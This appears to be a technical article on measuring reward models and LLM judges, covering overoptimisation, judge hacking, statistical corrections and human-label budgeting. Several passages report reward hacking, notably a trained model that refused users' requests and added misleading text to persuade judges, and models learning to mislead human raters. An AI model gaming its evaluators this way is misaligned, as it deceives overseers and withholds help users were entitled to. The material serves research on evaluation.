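Only five of the nine copies scored higher than the original Llama. The best led it by 38 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against it. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the copy with the lowest score.

Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of these results. Metrics based on the ranking of whole chatbots barely correlated with them, so a proxy that ranks systems well may still be a poor source of reward. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the results better than its average accuracy did, possibly because training can exploit any weakness. Scores on RewardBench, the main benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the results.

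Nine models are too few for firm conclusions. The benchmark's overall correlation with the training results was 0.77, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95 and would be wider after correcting for the number of metrics tried. The researchers had also picked the nine from RewardBench's high scorers, which left little variation for RewardBench to explain. It evidently couldn't separate good reward models from very good ones, but it might still identify bad ones.

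For RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their prompts from unpublished conversations with real users and checked for overlap with 20 common tests. The benchmark also contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", and a reward model loses points if it strongly prefers one right answer over another for no reason.

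Next, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. Their scores on the new benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The benchmark was a much weaker predictor of training results. In 17 runs of reinforcement learning, the weakest reward models gave poor results, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well.

Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the model being trained came from different base models, or when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models then gave little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model directly.

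Personal taste is harder still. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.26 with selection results and 0.37 with training results, though both were higher than for the two alternatives it tested.

### How selection finds a proxy's errors

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, so picking the highest score favours both good answers and overrated ones. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring of 16 answers will score 2.5 points above average, but only 1.25 points of that will be quality.

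With errors like these, the proxy exaggerates the improvement, but quality still rises with every extra candidate. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is useless but contains something that earns it the highest possible score. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so it would barely affect the proxy's measured accuracy on those pairs. The chance that the candidates include at least one such answer is 1.6% with 16 candidates, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000.

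Reinforcement learning can find answers that the proxy overrates without generating thousands at once. The model writes several answers, the proxy scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A feature that the proxy overrates then appears more often in the next round and earns more reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

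Overoptimisation happens when a proxy's score keeps rising but the quality it stood for levels off or falls. A proxy that worked before training can become useless afterwards. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from their original models. On summaries from models trained with human feedback, ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 50% of comparisons, no better than chance, while their own reward models agreed on 62%.

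### The first measured curves

Stiennon and colleagues also used human judgments to measure overoptimisation. They trained a series of models against one reward model, letting each move a different distance from the starting model, and labelers compared the results with summaries written by Reddit users. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, and eventually the summaries that the reward model scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less.

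Human labels were too expensive for measuring many such curves, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxies on its labels, optimised against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance, *d*, which is the square root of the KL divergence between the new model and the starting one. KL divergence takes answers written by the new model and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. Quality, measured relative to the starting model, followed these formulas:

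best of *n* answers: quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: quality = d(α − β log d)

Here α (alpha) describes the initial improvement and β (beta) describes how quickly overoptimisation erodes it. For best-of-*n*, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

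For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table shows what the formula would give for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Picking from more answers moves the output only slowly away from the starting model, which limits the damage. Training can move it much further, and one model in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment reached a KL divergence of 250, or a *d* of about 16. However, equal values of *d* don't mean equal overoptimisation under the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than picking did to achieve the same improvement.

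The best-of-*n* formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both raised the peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Making the language model larger didn't make overoptimisation worse, though only two sizes were compared.

Bad proxies can fail much earlier than these curves suggest. On the coding problems in Frick and colleagues' benchmark, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew, even though it never exceeded 32. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, so training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

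### Training against newer judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b in place of people. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores, then used those judges to train three small language models.

Judges that scored without reasoning first gave the trained models scores that rose to nearly 9, while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave those models eventually fell. Larger judges led to a higher peak in gpt-oss-120b's scores and delayed the fall, but none prevented it.

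Reasoning judges appeared to solve the problem, because the models trained with them also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Agreement measured before training hadn't predicted this. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, slightly below the 0.88 of a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason.

The researchers then read 100 outputs from one of the successful models and found that it refused users' requests and added misleading text that persuaded judges to approve of the refusals. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn about this pattern didn't help. The refusing model also scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with another model's, so neither a different judge nor pairwise comparison had exposed the failure. Current judges might catch this trick, but the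 result shows how misleading an evaluation can be when every score comes from a model.

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because the problems have known solutions. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, rewarding answers that a prompted judge accepted as correct. The judges did not see the solutions. These are the results for the smaller model, which solved 33% of test problems before this training. Pair accuracy is how often a judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one.

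| Judge | Pair accuracy before training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, late in training | Test problems right after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83% | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 76% | 43% | 99% | 2% |

Even the best judge went from accepting a sixth of wrong answers to accepting almost half. Judges with higher pair accuracy generally stayed more reliable, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge differed in pair accuracy by only six points from an OLMo judge of the same size that accepted nearly everything. Pair accuracy before training therefore helps to choose between judges, but does little to predict how reliable the chosen one will remain.

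None of the 12 combinations of judge and model that Wang tested raised average test accuracy by more than 4 points, so these runs don't show the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. With rewards based on the known solutions, the larger model gained 5.4 points. The smaller model made no clear gain even with those rewards, so the judges may not have caused its lack of progress. But its decline under the weaker judges was much larger than any decline in the runs that used the known solutions.

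### Remedies during training

A common precaution is to penalise the model for drifting away from its starting point. The reward becomes

proxy score − λ log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. If training works perfectly, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(score/λ), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

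The strength matters a lot. In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the starting model gives a bad answer 2% of the time, and the proxy scores that answer one point above every other answer. After training, the model gives the bad answer 5% of the time if λ is 1, 53% if λ is 0.25, and almost always if λ is 0.1.

The penalty limits drift but doesn't make the proxy more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping the training early, since quality at any given distance from the starting model was no better with the penalty than without it. Liu and colleagues also found that the penalty didn't prevent overoptimisation. To choose a good value for λ, a team still needs human labels to find where quality peaks.

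Fresh human labels address the cause by training the proxy on the kinds of answer it has started to overrate. Stiennon and colleagues repeatedly collected comparisons of their latest models' summaries. The data for their final reward model included more than 8,000 pairs in which both summaries came from models trained against the previous reward model.

Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would improve quality by

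β × d × log k

Two rounds would therefore add 0.69βd, and four would double that gain. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. New rounds would not correct the ordinary random errors that make the proxy exaggerate improvements.

Combining several judges can help if they overrate different answers. Suppose each of three judges overrates 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all three will overrate only 0.1% of bad answers, so using the lowest score as the reward removes most of the errors. But models share many errors, as the nine-judge study found, and GPT-4.1 also overrated the outputs that gpt-oss-120b overrated. Even when no model was being trained against the judges, the best panel in Frick and colleagues' tests matched 68.6% of human votes, compared with 67.7% for the best single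 judge. A panel is a reasonable precaution, but it can't replace checks by people.

### A checking procedure

A team should test its proxy on held-out pairs similar to those the proxy will later compare, using a metric suited to the decision that depends on the result.

| Use | What people should label | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Answers from the systems to be ranked, on the same prompts | Correlation with the human ranking, and whether errors favour particular systems |
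| Picking one of *n* answers | Sets of *n* answers from the model that will be used | Recovery, or how often the pick beats a random alternative |
| Supplying a reward | Answers from the current model and the starting model | Pair accuracy before training, then the current model's win rate over the starting model |

1. **Set aside prompts before building the proxy.** Nobody should use them to train a preference model, adjust a judge's instructions or choose between versions. When the proxy will supply a reward, keep enough prompts for several rounds of checks.

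2. **Test selection with the real number of candidates.** Measuring recovery requires human scores for every candidate. A cheaper method is to show people the judge's pick and one of the other answers, chosen at random. With 400 prompts, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If the picks win only half the time, selection is adding nothing.

3. **Try a short training run.** A benchmark can rule out weak reward models, but it can't show which of the better ones suits a particular base model. A team can train briefly with two or three candidates and have people compare the results.

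4. **Save several versions during training and have people compare each with the starting model.** Stop when the human win rate levels off, even if the proxy's score is still rising. Then go back to the best version, or collect new labels on current outputs and retrain the proxy.

5. **Read the highest-scoring outputs.** A win rate shows that something has gone wrong, but reading the outputs can reveal what the proxy is rewarding.

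The team should repeat the relevant check whenever it changes the judge, its instructions, the base model, the kinds of prompt or the number of candidates. It should also check when the proxy's score jumps suddenly during training. The scores that reasoning judges gave Liu and colleagues' models rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the models had discovered how to mislead the judges.

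## Combining a few human labels with many model labels

A team that has labelled a few hundred pairs to check a model judge can also use those labels to correct the judge's results on thousands of other pairs.

### Correcting a win rate

Suppose a team wants to know how often people would prefer system A to system B. A model judge compares the two systems on 10,000 prompts and picks A 60% of the time. People label another 100 pairs, which form the calibration set. On these pairs, the judge picks A 62% of the time and people pick A 55% of the time, so the judge overstates the preference for A by 7 points. Subtracting 7 points from 60% gives an estimate of 53%.

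This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023:

estimate = judge's average on unlabelled pairs − (judge's average on calibration set − people's average on calibration set)

The estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased, as long as the calibration set is a random sample of the pairs the team is evaluating. If people labelled only easy pairs, or answers from an older version of A, the correction could be wrong.

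Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of this estimate:

variance = (variance of judge's verdicts) / N + (variance of judge's errors) / n

Here *N* is the number of unlabelled pairs and *n* is the size of the calibration set. A verdict for A counts as 1 and a verdict for B as 0, so an error is 1, 0 or −1. With 10,000 unlabelled pairs, the first term is almost zero, and the precision depends on how often the judge is wrong.

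In the example, suppose the judge wrongly picked A on 15 of the 100 labelled pairs and wrongly picked B on 8. The estimate of 53% then has a standard error of 4.8 points. Averaging the 100 human labels alone would give 55% with a standard error of 5.0 points. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore improves precision about as much as adding nine more human labels would.

A small change makes better use of them. The 53% is also people's 55% plus the difference between the judge's two averages, 60% − 62%. That difference suggests that the calibration set happened to include slightly too many pairs on which A did well. Since the judge is often wrong, the team should adjust for only part of the difference:

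estimate = people's average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled pairs − judge's average on calibration set)

The variance is lowest when λ (lambda) equals the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the verdicts. Here λ is 0.54, which gives an estimate of 53.9% with a standard error of 4.2 points. That is as precise as an estimate from about 139 human labels would be. Statisticians call this tuned version PPI++.

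### How many labels a judge saves

The saving depends on the correlation, ρ (rho), between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited judge verdicts, the tuned method makes each human label worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. If people choose each system equally often and the judge is equally accurate whichever one they prefer, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The table shows what 100 human labels are then worth.

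| Agreement with people | ρ | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 63 | 104 |
| 68% | 0.36 | 78 | 115 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 100 | 133 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 167 | 196 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 500 | 526 |

When a model judge agrees with people less than 75% of the time, the simple correction gives worse estimates than the human labels alone. Many of the judges in earlier sections matched only 65–70% of individual human votes, so the tuned version is normally the better choice.

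At 68% agreement, the saving is small but can still be worthwhile. If a human label costs $10 and a model verdict costs 1 cent, 1,000 verdicts cost $10 and replace about 13 labels, which would cost $130. But extra verdicts soon stop helping. At 85% agreement, 100 labels are equivalent to 164 when the model judges four pairs for every labelled one, and no number of verdicts can raise that above 196.

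Noise in the human labels also limits the saving. By the earlier estimate, even a perfect judge would match only about 83% of the single labels in OpenAI's summary study, so 100 of those labels combined with the judge's labels would be worth at most 179 human labels alone.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

An older method comes from medical testing, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs two error rates from the calibration set. In the example, people preferred A on 55 pairs and the judge agreed on 47 of them (85%). People preferred B on 45 pairs and the judge agreed on 30 (67%). If people's true preference for A is θ (theta), the judge should pick A at the rate

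0.85 × θ + 0.33 × (1 − θ)

Setting this equal to 60% and solving gives θ = 51%.

This method also amounts to choosing a value for λ, 1 / (the sum of the two agreement rates − 1), so all the methods can be compared directly.

| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 55.0% | 5.0 points |
| Tuned correction | 0.54 | 53.9% | 4.2 points |
| Simple correction | 1 | 53.0% | 4.8 points |
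| Error-rate correction | 1.92 | 51.2% | 7.9 points |

The best λ is never above 1, and variance keeps growing as λ rises past its best value. The error-rate correction uses a λ above 1 unless the judge is perfect, so it is less precise than the simple correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for large samples. It also proves that no other standard method beats the tuned correction when there are only two possible labels.

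They then tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pairing had 414 to 494 votes. They used a random 10% of the votes as the calibration set, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The tuned correction gave 90% intervals that were 27–30 points wide on average, compared with 35–44 for the simple correction and 76–96 for the error-rate correction. Without any correction, the judge's 90% interval never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and rival.

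The test leaves out the simplest alternative, averaging the human labels and ignoring the judge. With 41 to 49 labels, the usual formula gives that average a 90% interval about 23–26 points wide, slightly narrower than the tuned correction's, so the judges may have added nothing here. They were weak on these pairs, and their measured error rates imply that even unlimited verdicts would make 100 human labels worth only about 102 to 127.

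One possible advantage of the error-rate correction is that a team could take a judge's error rates from a large earlier study and apply them to a new pair of systems without collecting new labels. This works only if the rates stay the same. Chen and colleagues found that the sum of GPT-4o-mini's two agreement rates ranged from 1.14 to 1.43 depending on the rival, although much of that difference could be due to chance because the samples were small. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds error rates into its estimate, and can let them differ between kinds of output.

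### Using the judge only where it helps

A judge may be good at some kinds of question and useless at others. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, propose filtered prediction-powered inference, which uses a model's predictions only where they are informative.

For example, a judge might agree with people on 85% of coding questions and 50% of questions asking for advice. If there are equally many of each, overall agreement is 67.5%, and the tuned correction makes 100 human labels worth 114. If the team instead counts the judge's verdict on every advice question as half a win for each system, the random verdicts no longer add noise and 100 human labels are worth 132. The estimate stays unbiased because the team applies the same rule to labelled and unlabelled pairs.

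In simulations of estimating an average from 50 to 500 labels, filtering gave smaller errors than the tuned correction in every setting. The tuned correction was sometimes no more accurate than the labels alone, because λ also has to be estimated from the data. But Xu and Sun designed these simulations so that the predictions were informative in some places and misleading in others, a situation in which filtering should help most.

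Finding the informative questions also takes labels. With 50 labels on each kind of question, each agreement rate has a margin of error of 10 to 14 percentage points. A team with a small calibration set should therefore choose a few broad groups in advance, such as coding and advice, instead of searching for many small ones.

### The limit when the judge is no better than the system

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on how many labels a judge can save. Their main result makes four assumptions:

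- Each output has a true score of 0 or 1, and the judge also gives it 0 or 1.
- The team has a random sample of true scores and as many judge scores as it wants.
- The estimate must be unbiased.
- The judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it is evaluating.

Under these conditions, no method can reduce the number of true scores needed by more than half.

For example, suppose a model and its judge each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge rejects any answer that differs from its own. The judge is most useful if the two never make mistakes on the same question. It then rejects the 10% of answers that are wrong, but also another 10% that are right, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Its scores correlate at 0.67 with the true ones, which makes 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores as informative as 180 human labels alone. If the two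 always make the same mistakes, the judge accepts every answer and doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

For a model with accuracy *b*, adding the judge's labels makes 100 human labels worth at most 200 × *b*, so the gain approaches a doubling as *b* approaches 1. The same arithmetic applies to win rates. If people prefer a system in 70% of its comparisons and the judge agrees with people on 70% of them, 100 human labels are worth at most 140.

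In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than half, and only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. A somewhat weaker version of the limit also holds when the judge gives probabilities.

The limit is most restrictive for the newest systems, which may be better than any available judge. It doesn't apply if a reference answer or other help makes the judge more accurate than the system. The limit also applies to people, so labels from crowdworkers who are no more accurate than the system they are judging can't replace more than half of the expert labels.

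Skipping the correction does not avoid the limit. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with an agreement rate of *r* can have a bias of up to 1 − *r* in either direction. A judge with 85% agreement could therefore overrate one system by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further assumptions, it could rank them in the wrong order even if their true scores differed by almost 30 points.

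A judge can even completely reverse the order of the models it ranks. This happens if two models answer yes-or-no questions, both are right whenever the judge is right, and the better model is also right on some further questions. The judge is wrong on all of those, so it marks the better model's correct answers as mistakes and the weaker model's mistakes as correct. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, but Llama 3 70B, a judge with 79% accuracy on MMLU, badly scrambled the order of the ten best models on a 2024 leaderboard.

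### Choosing which pairs people see

So far, people have labelled a random sample. They can contribute more if the team sends them the pairs on which the judge is least reliable.

Suppose a model judge marks half its comparisons as clear and half as close. It agrees with people on 95% of the clear pairs and 55% of the close ones, or 75% overall. With a single tuned correction for all pairs, 100 human labels on random pairs are as informative as 133 without the model. Correcting the two groups separately raises this to 169, because the model's verdicts are much more reliable on clear pairs. Taking 70 of the human labels from close pairs and 30 from clear ones raises it to 195.

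The 70–30 split comes from giving each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), which measures how much uncertainty the judge's verdicts leave. The team then has to average the two groups' estimates, weighted by group size, because pooling all 100 labels would give the close pairs too much influence.

Some human labels should still go to pairs that look easy. In the nine-judge study, even unanimous verdicts were sometimes wrong, and people who labelled only disputed items would have missed those errors.

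The calculation is different when each verdict matters separately, as when it will become a training label. A human label then helps only if it is more reliable than the judge's verdict, and people often disagree on close pairs too. If two people agree on only 55% of close pairs, and their errors are independent, each is right about 66% of the time, and a majority of three is right only 73% of the time. A team should therefore look for pairs that confuse the judge but that people find easy. For the rest, recording a tie may be better than paying for more votes.

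### Separating close pairs from unreliable judges

*BayesJudge* tries to estimate where the disagreement on a pair comes from. Its statistical model gives each pair a strength of preference and a tendency to produce ties. It also estimates how often each human rater confuses one answer with another, and how strongly each model judge favours the first position. For each pair, it outputs the probabilities that A is better, that B is better, and that they tie.

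Showing each pair in both orders lets the method separate preference from position. Take the logarithm of the judge's odds in favour of A. If it is 1.2 when A comes first and −0.4 when A comes second, then

preference = (1.2 + (−0.4)) / 4 = 0.2

position = (1.2 − (−0.4)) / 4 = 0.4

so position affects this judge twice as much as the content does. With only one order, no amount of data could separate the two.

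The paper also proves that labels without a tie option can't show how often a pair is really a tie. Raters who are forced to choose might split evenly because nobody sees a difference, or because half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. A team that plans to use disagreement to decide where to use its labels should therefore let raters declare ties.

The researchers tested the method on article summaries judged by three experts, five crowdworkers and GPT-4o-mini. They hid one person's labels at a time and predicted them from the remaining evidence. With three possible answers, random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

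| Evidence | Accuracy on experts | Accuracy on crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| People and model judge | 65.3% | 42.3% |
| People only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| Model judge only | 59.5% | 39.2% |

Adding the model judge made predictions of experts' labels much better and predictions of crowdworkers' labels much worse. Averaged over all eight people, the version without the model judge looks better (59% against 51%) because there are more crowdworkers. But in Anand's analysis of expert and crowdworker scores for article summaries, the crowdworkers' scores carried almost no information about which system was better. A team that counted every rater equally could therefore reject the model judge even though it helps predict the experts' labels.

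The method's uncertainty also correlated with disagreement among people, at 0.40. On a scale where an even three-way split scores 1.10, average human disagreement was 0.42 for the fifth of pairs with the least uncertainty and 0.84 for the fifth with the most. Nearly all of the increase came between the lowest fifth and the next one, so the method's uncertainty is useful for identifying clear pairs but poor for ranking the rest.

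Some of the correlation may also arise because the model normally uses the human votes to calculate its uncertainty. A team deciding where to send pairs needs an uncertainty estimate before anyone votes. The researchers have not yet tested whether using the method to assign pairs to people improves the final results.

### Labels for calibrating a panel

A team also needs human labels to turn the votes of a panel of judges into a probability that people will prefer an answer. The number of labels it needs depends mainly on how flexible the method for combining the votes is.

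The most flexible method is a table with a separate human preference rate for every pattern of votes. Seven judges who each choose A or B can produce 128 patterns. With 500 labels, the average pattern would have only about four, so its estimated rate would have a standard error of about 25 percentage points. If the judges can also declare ties, there are 2,187 patterns, and most would have no labels. A weighted average of the seven votes requires estimating only seven weights and a constant.

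*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared tables with simpler methods on four datasets, using up to seven judges and five label counts. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and label count, and the difference was statistically clear in 11 of those 16.

A table of vote patterns can be the more accurate method when the meaning of one judge's vote depends on the others. For example, two judges might both favour long answers, so their agreement is weak evidence when one answer is much longer. In an artificial dataset where the right answer depended on the combination of six judges' votes, the table's squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover all the patterns.

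A team also needs some of the human labels to choose which judges to include, some to fit the method that combines them, and some to decide which version to use. Trying more versions increases the chance that one looks best by luck, so a team with a few hundred labels should compare only a handful of versions. Zhu and colleagues recommend adding complexity only when it improves results on the labels kept for choosing between versions.

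### Making training data with people and models

Training a preference model takes far more labels than measuring a win rate, so it is more tempting to let models supply most of them.

The Skywork-Reward-V2 project did this on a large scale, starting with about 40 million pairs and keeping 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, and language models used those examples to guide further labelling. In the second stage, which involved no people, preference models trained on the earlier data helped decide which of the remaining pairs to keep. The high RewardBench 2 score described earlier doesn't show how much the human checks contributed and how much the number of pairs did.

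### Spreading labels through a model's activations

A team with only a few hundred labels can try to use them to infer labels for other pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) does this with a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text.

1. People label 500 pairs.
2. The model reads each response, and software records the activations from its middle layers at the last token.
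3. A small linear classifier, called a probe, learns to tell the preferred responses from the rejected ones.
4. The probe labels up to 50,000 new pairs.
5. The team trains the model on the new labels.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the probes matched 57–62% of human labels. The paper describes this as close to the ceiling, because two annotators agree about 63% of the time. But by the calculation used for OpenAI's labelers, 63% agreement between people means that a perfect judge would match about 75% of single labels, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The probes did beat prompting on this dataset, where models with up to 14 billion parameters did no better than chance when asked to choose.

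The researchers then compared a model trained on the probe's labels with one trained directly on the 500 human labels. Another language model judged 500 pairs of responses from the two models.

| Model trained | Probe labels win | Ties | Direct training wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0% | 24.4% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2% | 28.5% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0% | 24.4% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8% | 35.8% | 30.4% |
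| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6% | 42.0% | 30.4% |

Only the first two differences are too large to put down to chance. When direct training used 1,000 human labels, the probe method still did better for four of the five models. With 2,500, the probe method did worse for all five. Spreading labels is therefore most useful to a team that can't collect a couple of thousand labels.

The training method needs to allow for errors in the new labels. With DPO, the smallest model lost to one trained on all the original labels by 63% to 17%. Treating each probe label as 75% certain instead of 100% narrowed the margin to 40% against 25%.

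The approach may be especially useful for groups whose preferences differ from those that AI companies usually train for. On PRISM, which contains preferences from people in many countries, activations for preferred and rejected responses were clearly separated in a model that had only learned to predict text, but much less so after the model's standard preference training. A team could therefore fit its probe to the earlier version of the model. But a language model judged nearly all the comparisons between trained models, and it could miss the preferences of such groups. A small check with four human annotators on 250 pairs from the Anthropic data gave results in the same direction.

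### Correcting model labels during training

Prediction-powered inference can also correct the training process itself. At each step, training calculates a gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights. A team can calculate one gradient from the human labels, one from the judge's labels on the same pairs, and one from the judge's labels on many other pairs. The unbiased method combines them just as the tuned correction does for a win rate:

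human gradient + λ × (judge's gradient on other pairs − judge's gradient on the human-labelled pairs)

With few human labels, this is still noisy, however many labels the judge supplies. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Their method gives the human correction a weight *a* between 0 and 1. With a very large number of judge labels, the best weight is

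a = bias² / (bias² + noise / n)

where *n* is the number of human-labelled pairs at each step and the bias is the judge's effect on the gradient. If the squared bias is 0.01 and the noise is 1, the weight is 0.33 with 50 human labels and 0.83 with 500. The method therefore relies more on people when the judge is more biased or when there are enough human labels to measure its errors well. It estimates the weights during training, so nobody has to set them by hand.

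The researchers trained the head of a three-billion-parameter preference model on a dataset of about 80,000 pairs. They kept the original labels for 5% of the training pairs, roughly 3,900, and had another model label the rest. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 held-out pairs for labelling models of different quality.

| Labelling model's agreement with original labels | Original labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
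|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row. In the last row, the labelling model had a random head and agreed with the original labels no more often than chance, so its labels carried no useful information. Accuracy still rose by five points, about five times the standard error of a single result. Something other than the labels' content must have produced that gain. For example, the extra labels may have discouraged the model being trained from memorising the small labelled set. Only the further two to seven points in the other rows are likely to come from the labelling models' judgements.

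Most of the other experiments simulated the labelling model by randomly reversing 5–20% of the original labels. With 1% of the original labels kept and 20% of the rest reversed, ABC-Align reached 77%, compared with 70% for the unbiased correction and 64% for the original labels alone. But a model that agreed with 80% of the original labels would be better than most of the judges tested on human votes in earlier sections, and random reversals are easier to learn from than a consistent preference for long answers.

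Frankel and colleagues also trained a language model with DPO on UltraFeedback, reversing 10% of the labels outside the small trusted set. With 5% of the original labels, ABC-Align picked the preferred response 72% of the time, compared with 68% for training on six times as many original labels alone. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's original labels, so the experiment shows that the method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed, but it doesn't show that the method can recover what people prefer.

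## Judging answers that people cannot easily check

Most of the checks so far test a judge by its agreement with human choices, which works only where people judge well. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of technical answers, each with one right answer and one wrong one. The right answer sounds more convincing in 70 pairs, and the wrong one does in the other 30. If raters are short of time and always pick the more convincing answer, they are right on 70 pairs. A model that does the same agrees with them on all 100 pairs, while a model that always picks the right answer agrees with them on only 70. A team choosing its judge by agreement would therefore reject the more accurate model.

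In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked programmers to judge whether programs written by a model were correct, and compared their verdicts with two automatic checks. Passing all of a problem's tests, about 34 on average, had a correlation of 0.49 with the programmers' verdicts. Passing just the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two programmers, so the weaker check looks better when judged by agreement with people.

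### Taste and error

Two raters can reasonably prefer different answers if one wants detail and the other wants a short answer, and vote shares describe that kind of disagreement well. But if they disagree about whether a program works, one of them is wrong, and vote shares can't settle which.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to determine whether model judges disagree because they assess the qualities of answers differently or because they weigh those qualities differently. For 50,013 pairs of answers, 21 models chose a winner and also compared the answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. With two models excluded for severe position bias, judges that picked different winners still agreed on 86% of the comparisons of individual qualities. For example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home workout plans, though all 19 found the same plan more specific.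 Much of the disagreement therefore came from how judges weighed qualities they had assessed the same way.

Judges agreed much less about facts than the average suggests. When they picked different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 66% on which had the more correct final answer and 64% on which was more factually accurate. In each disagreement about accuracy, at least one judge was wrong unless the two answers were equally accurate.

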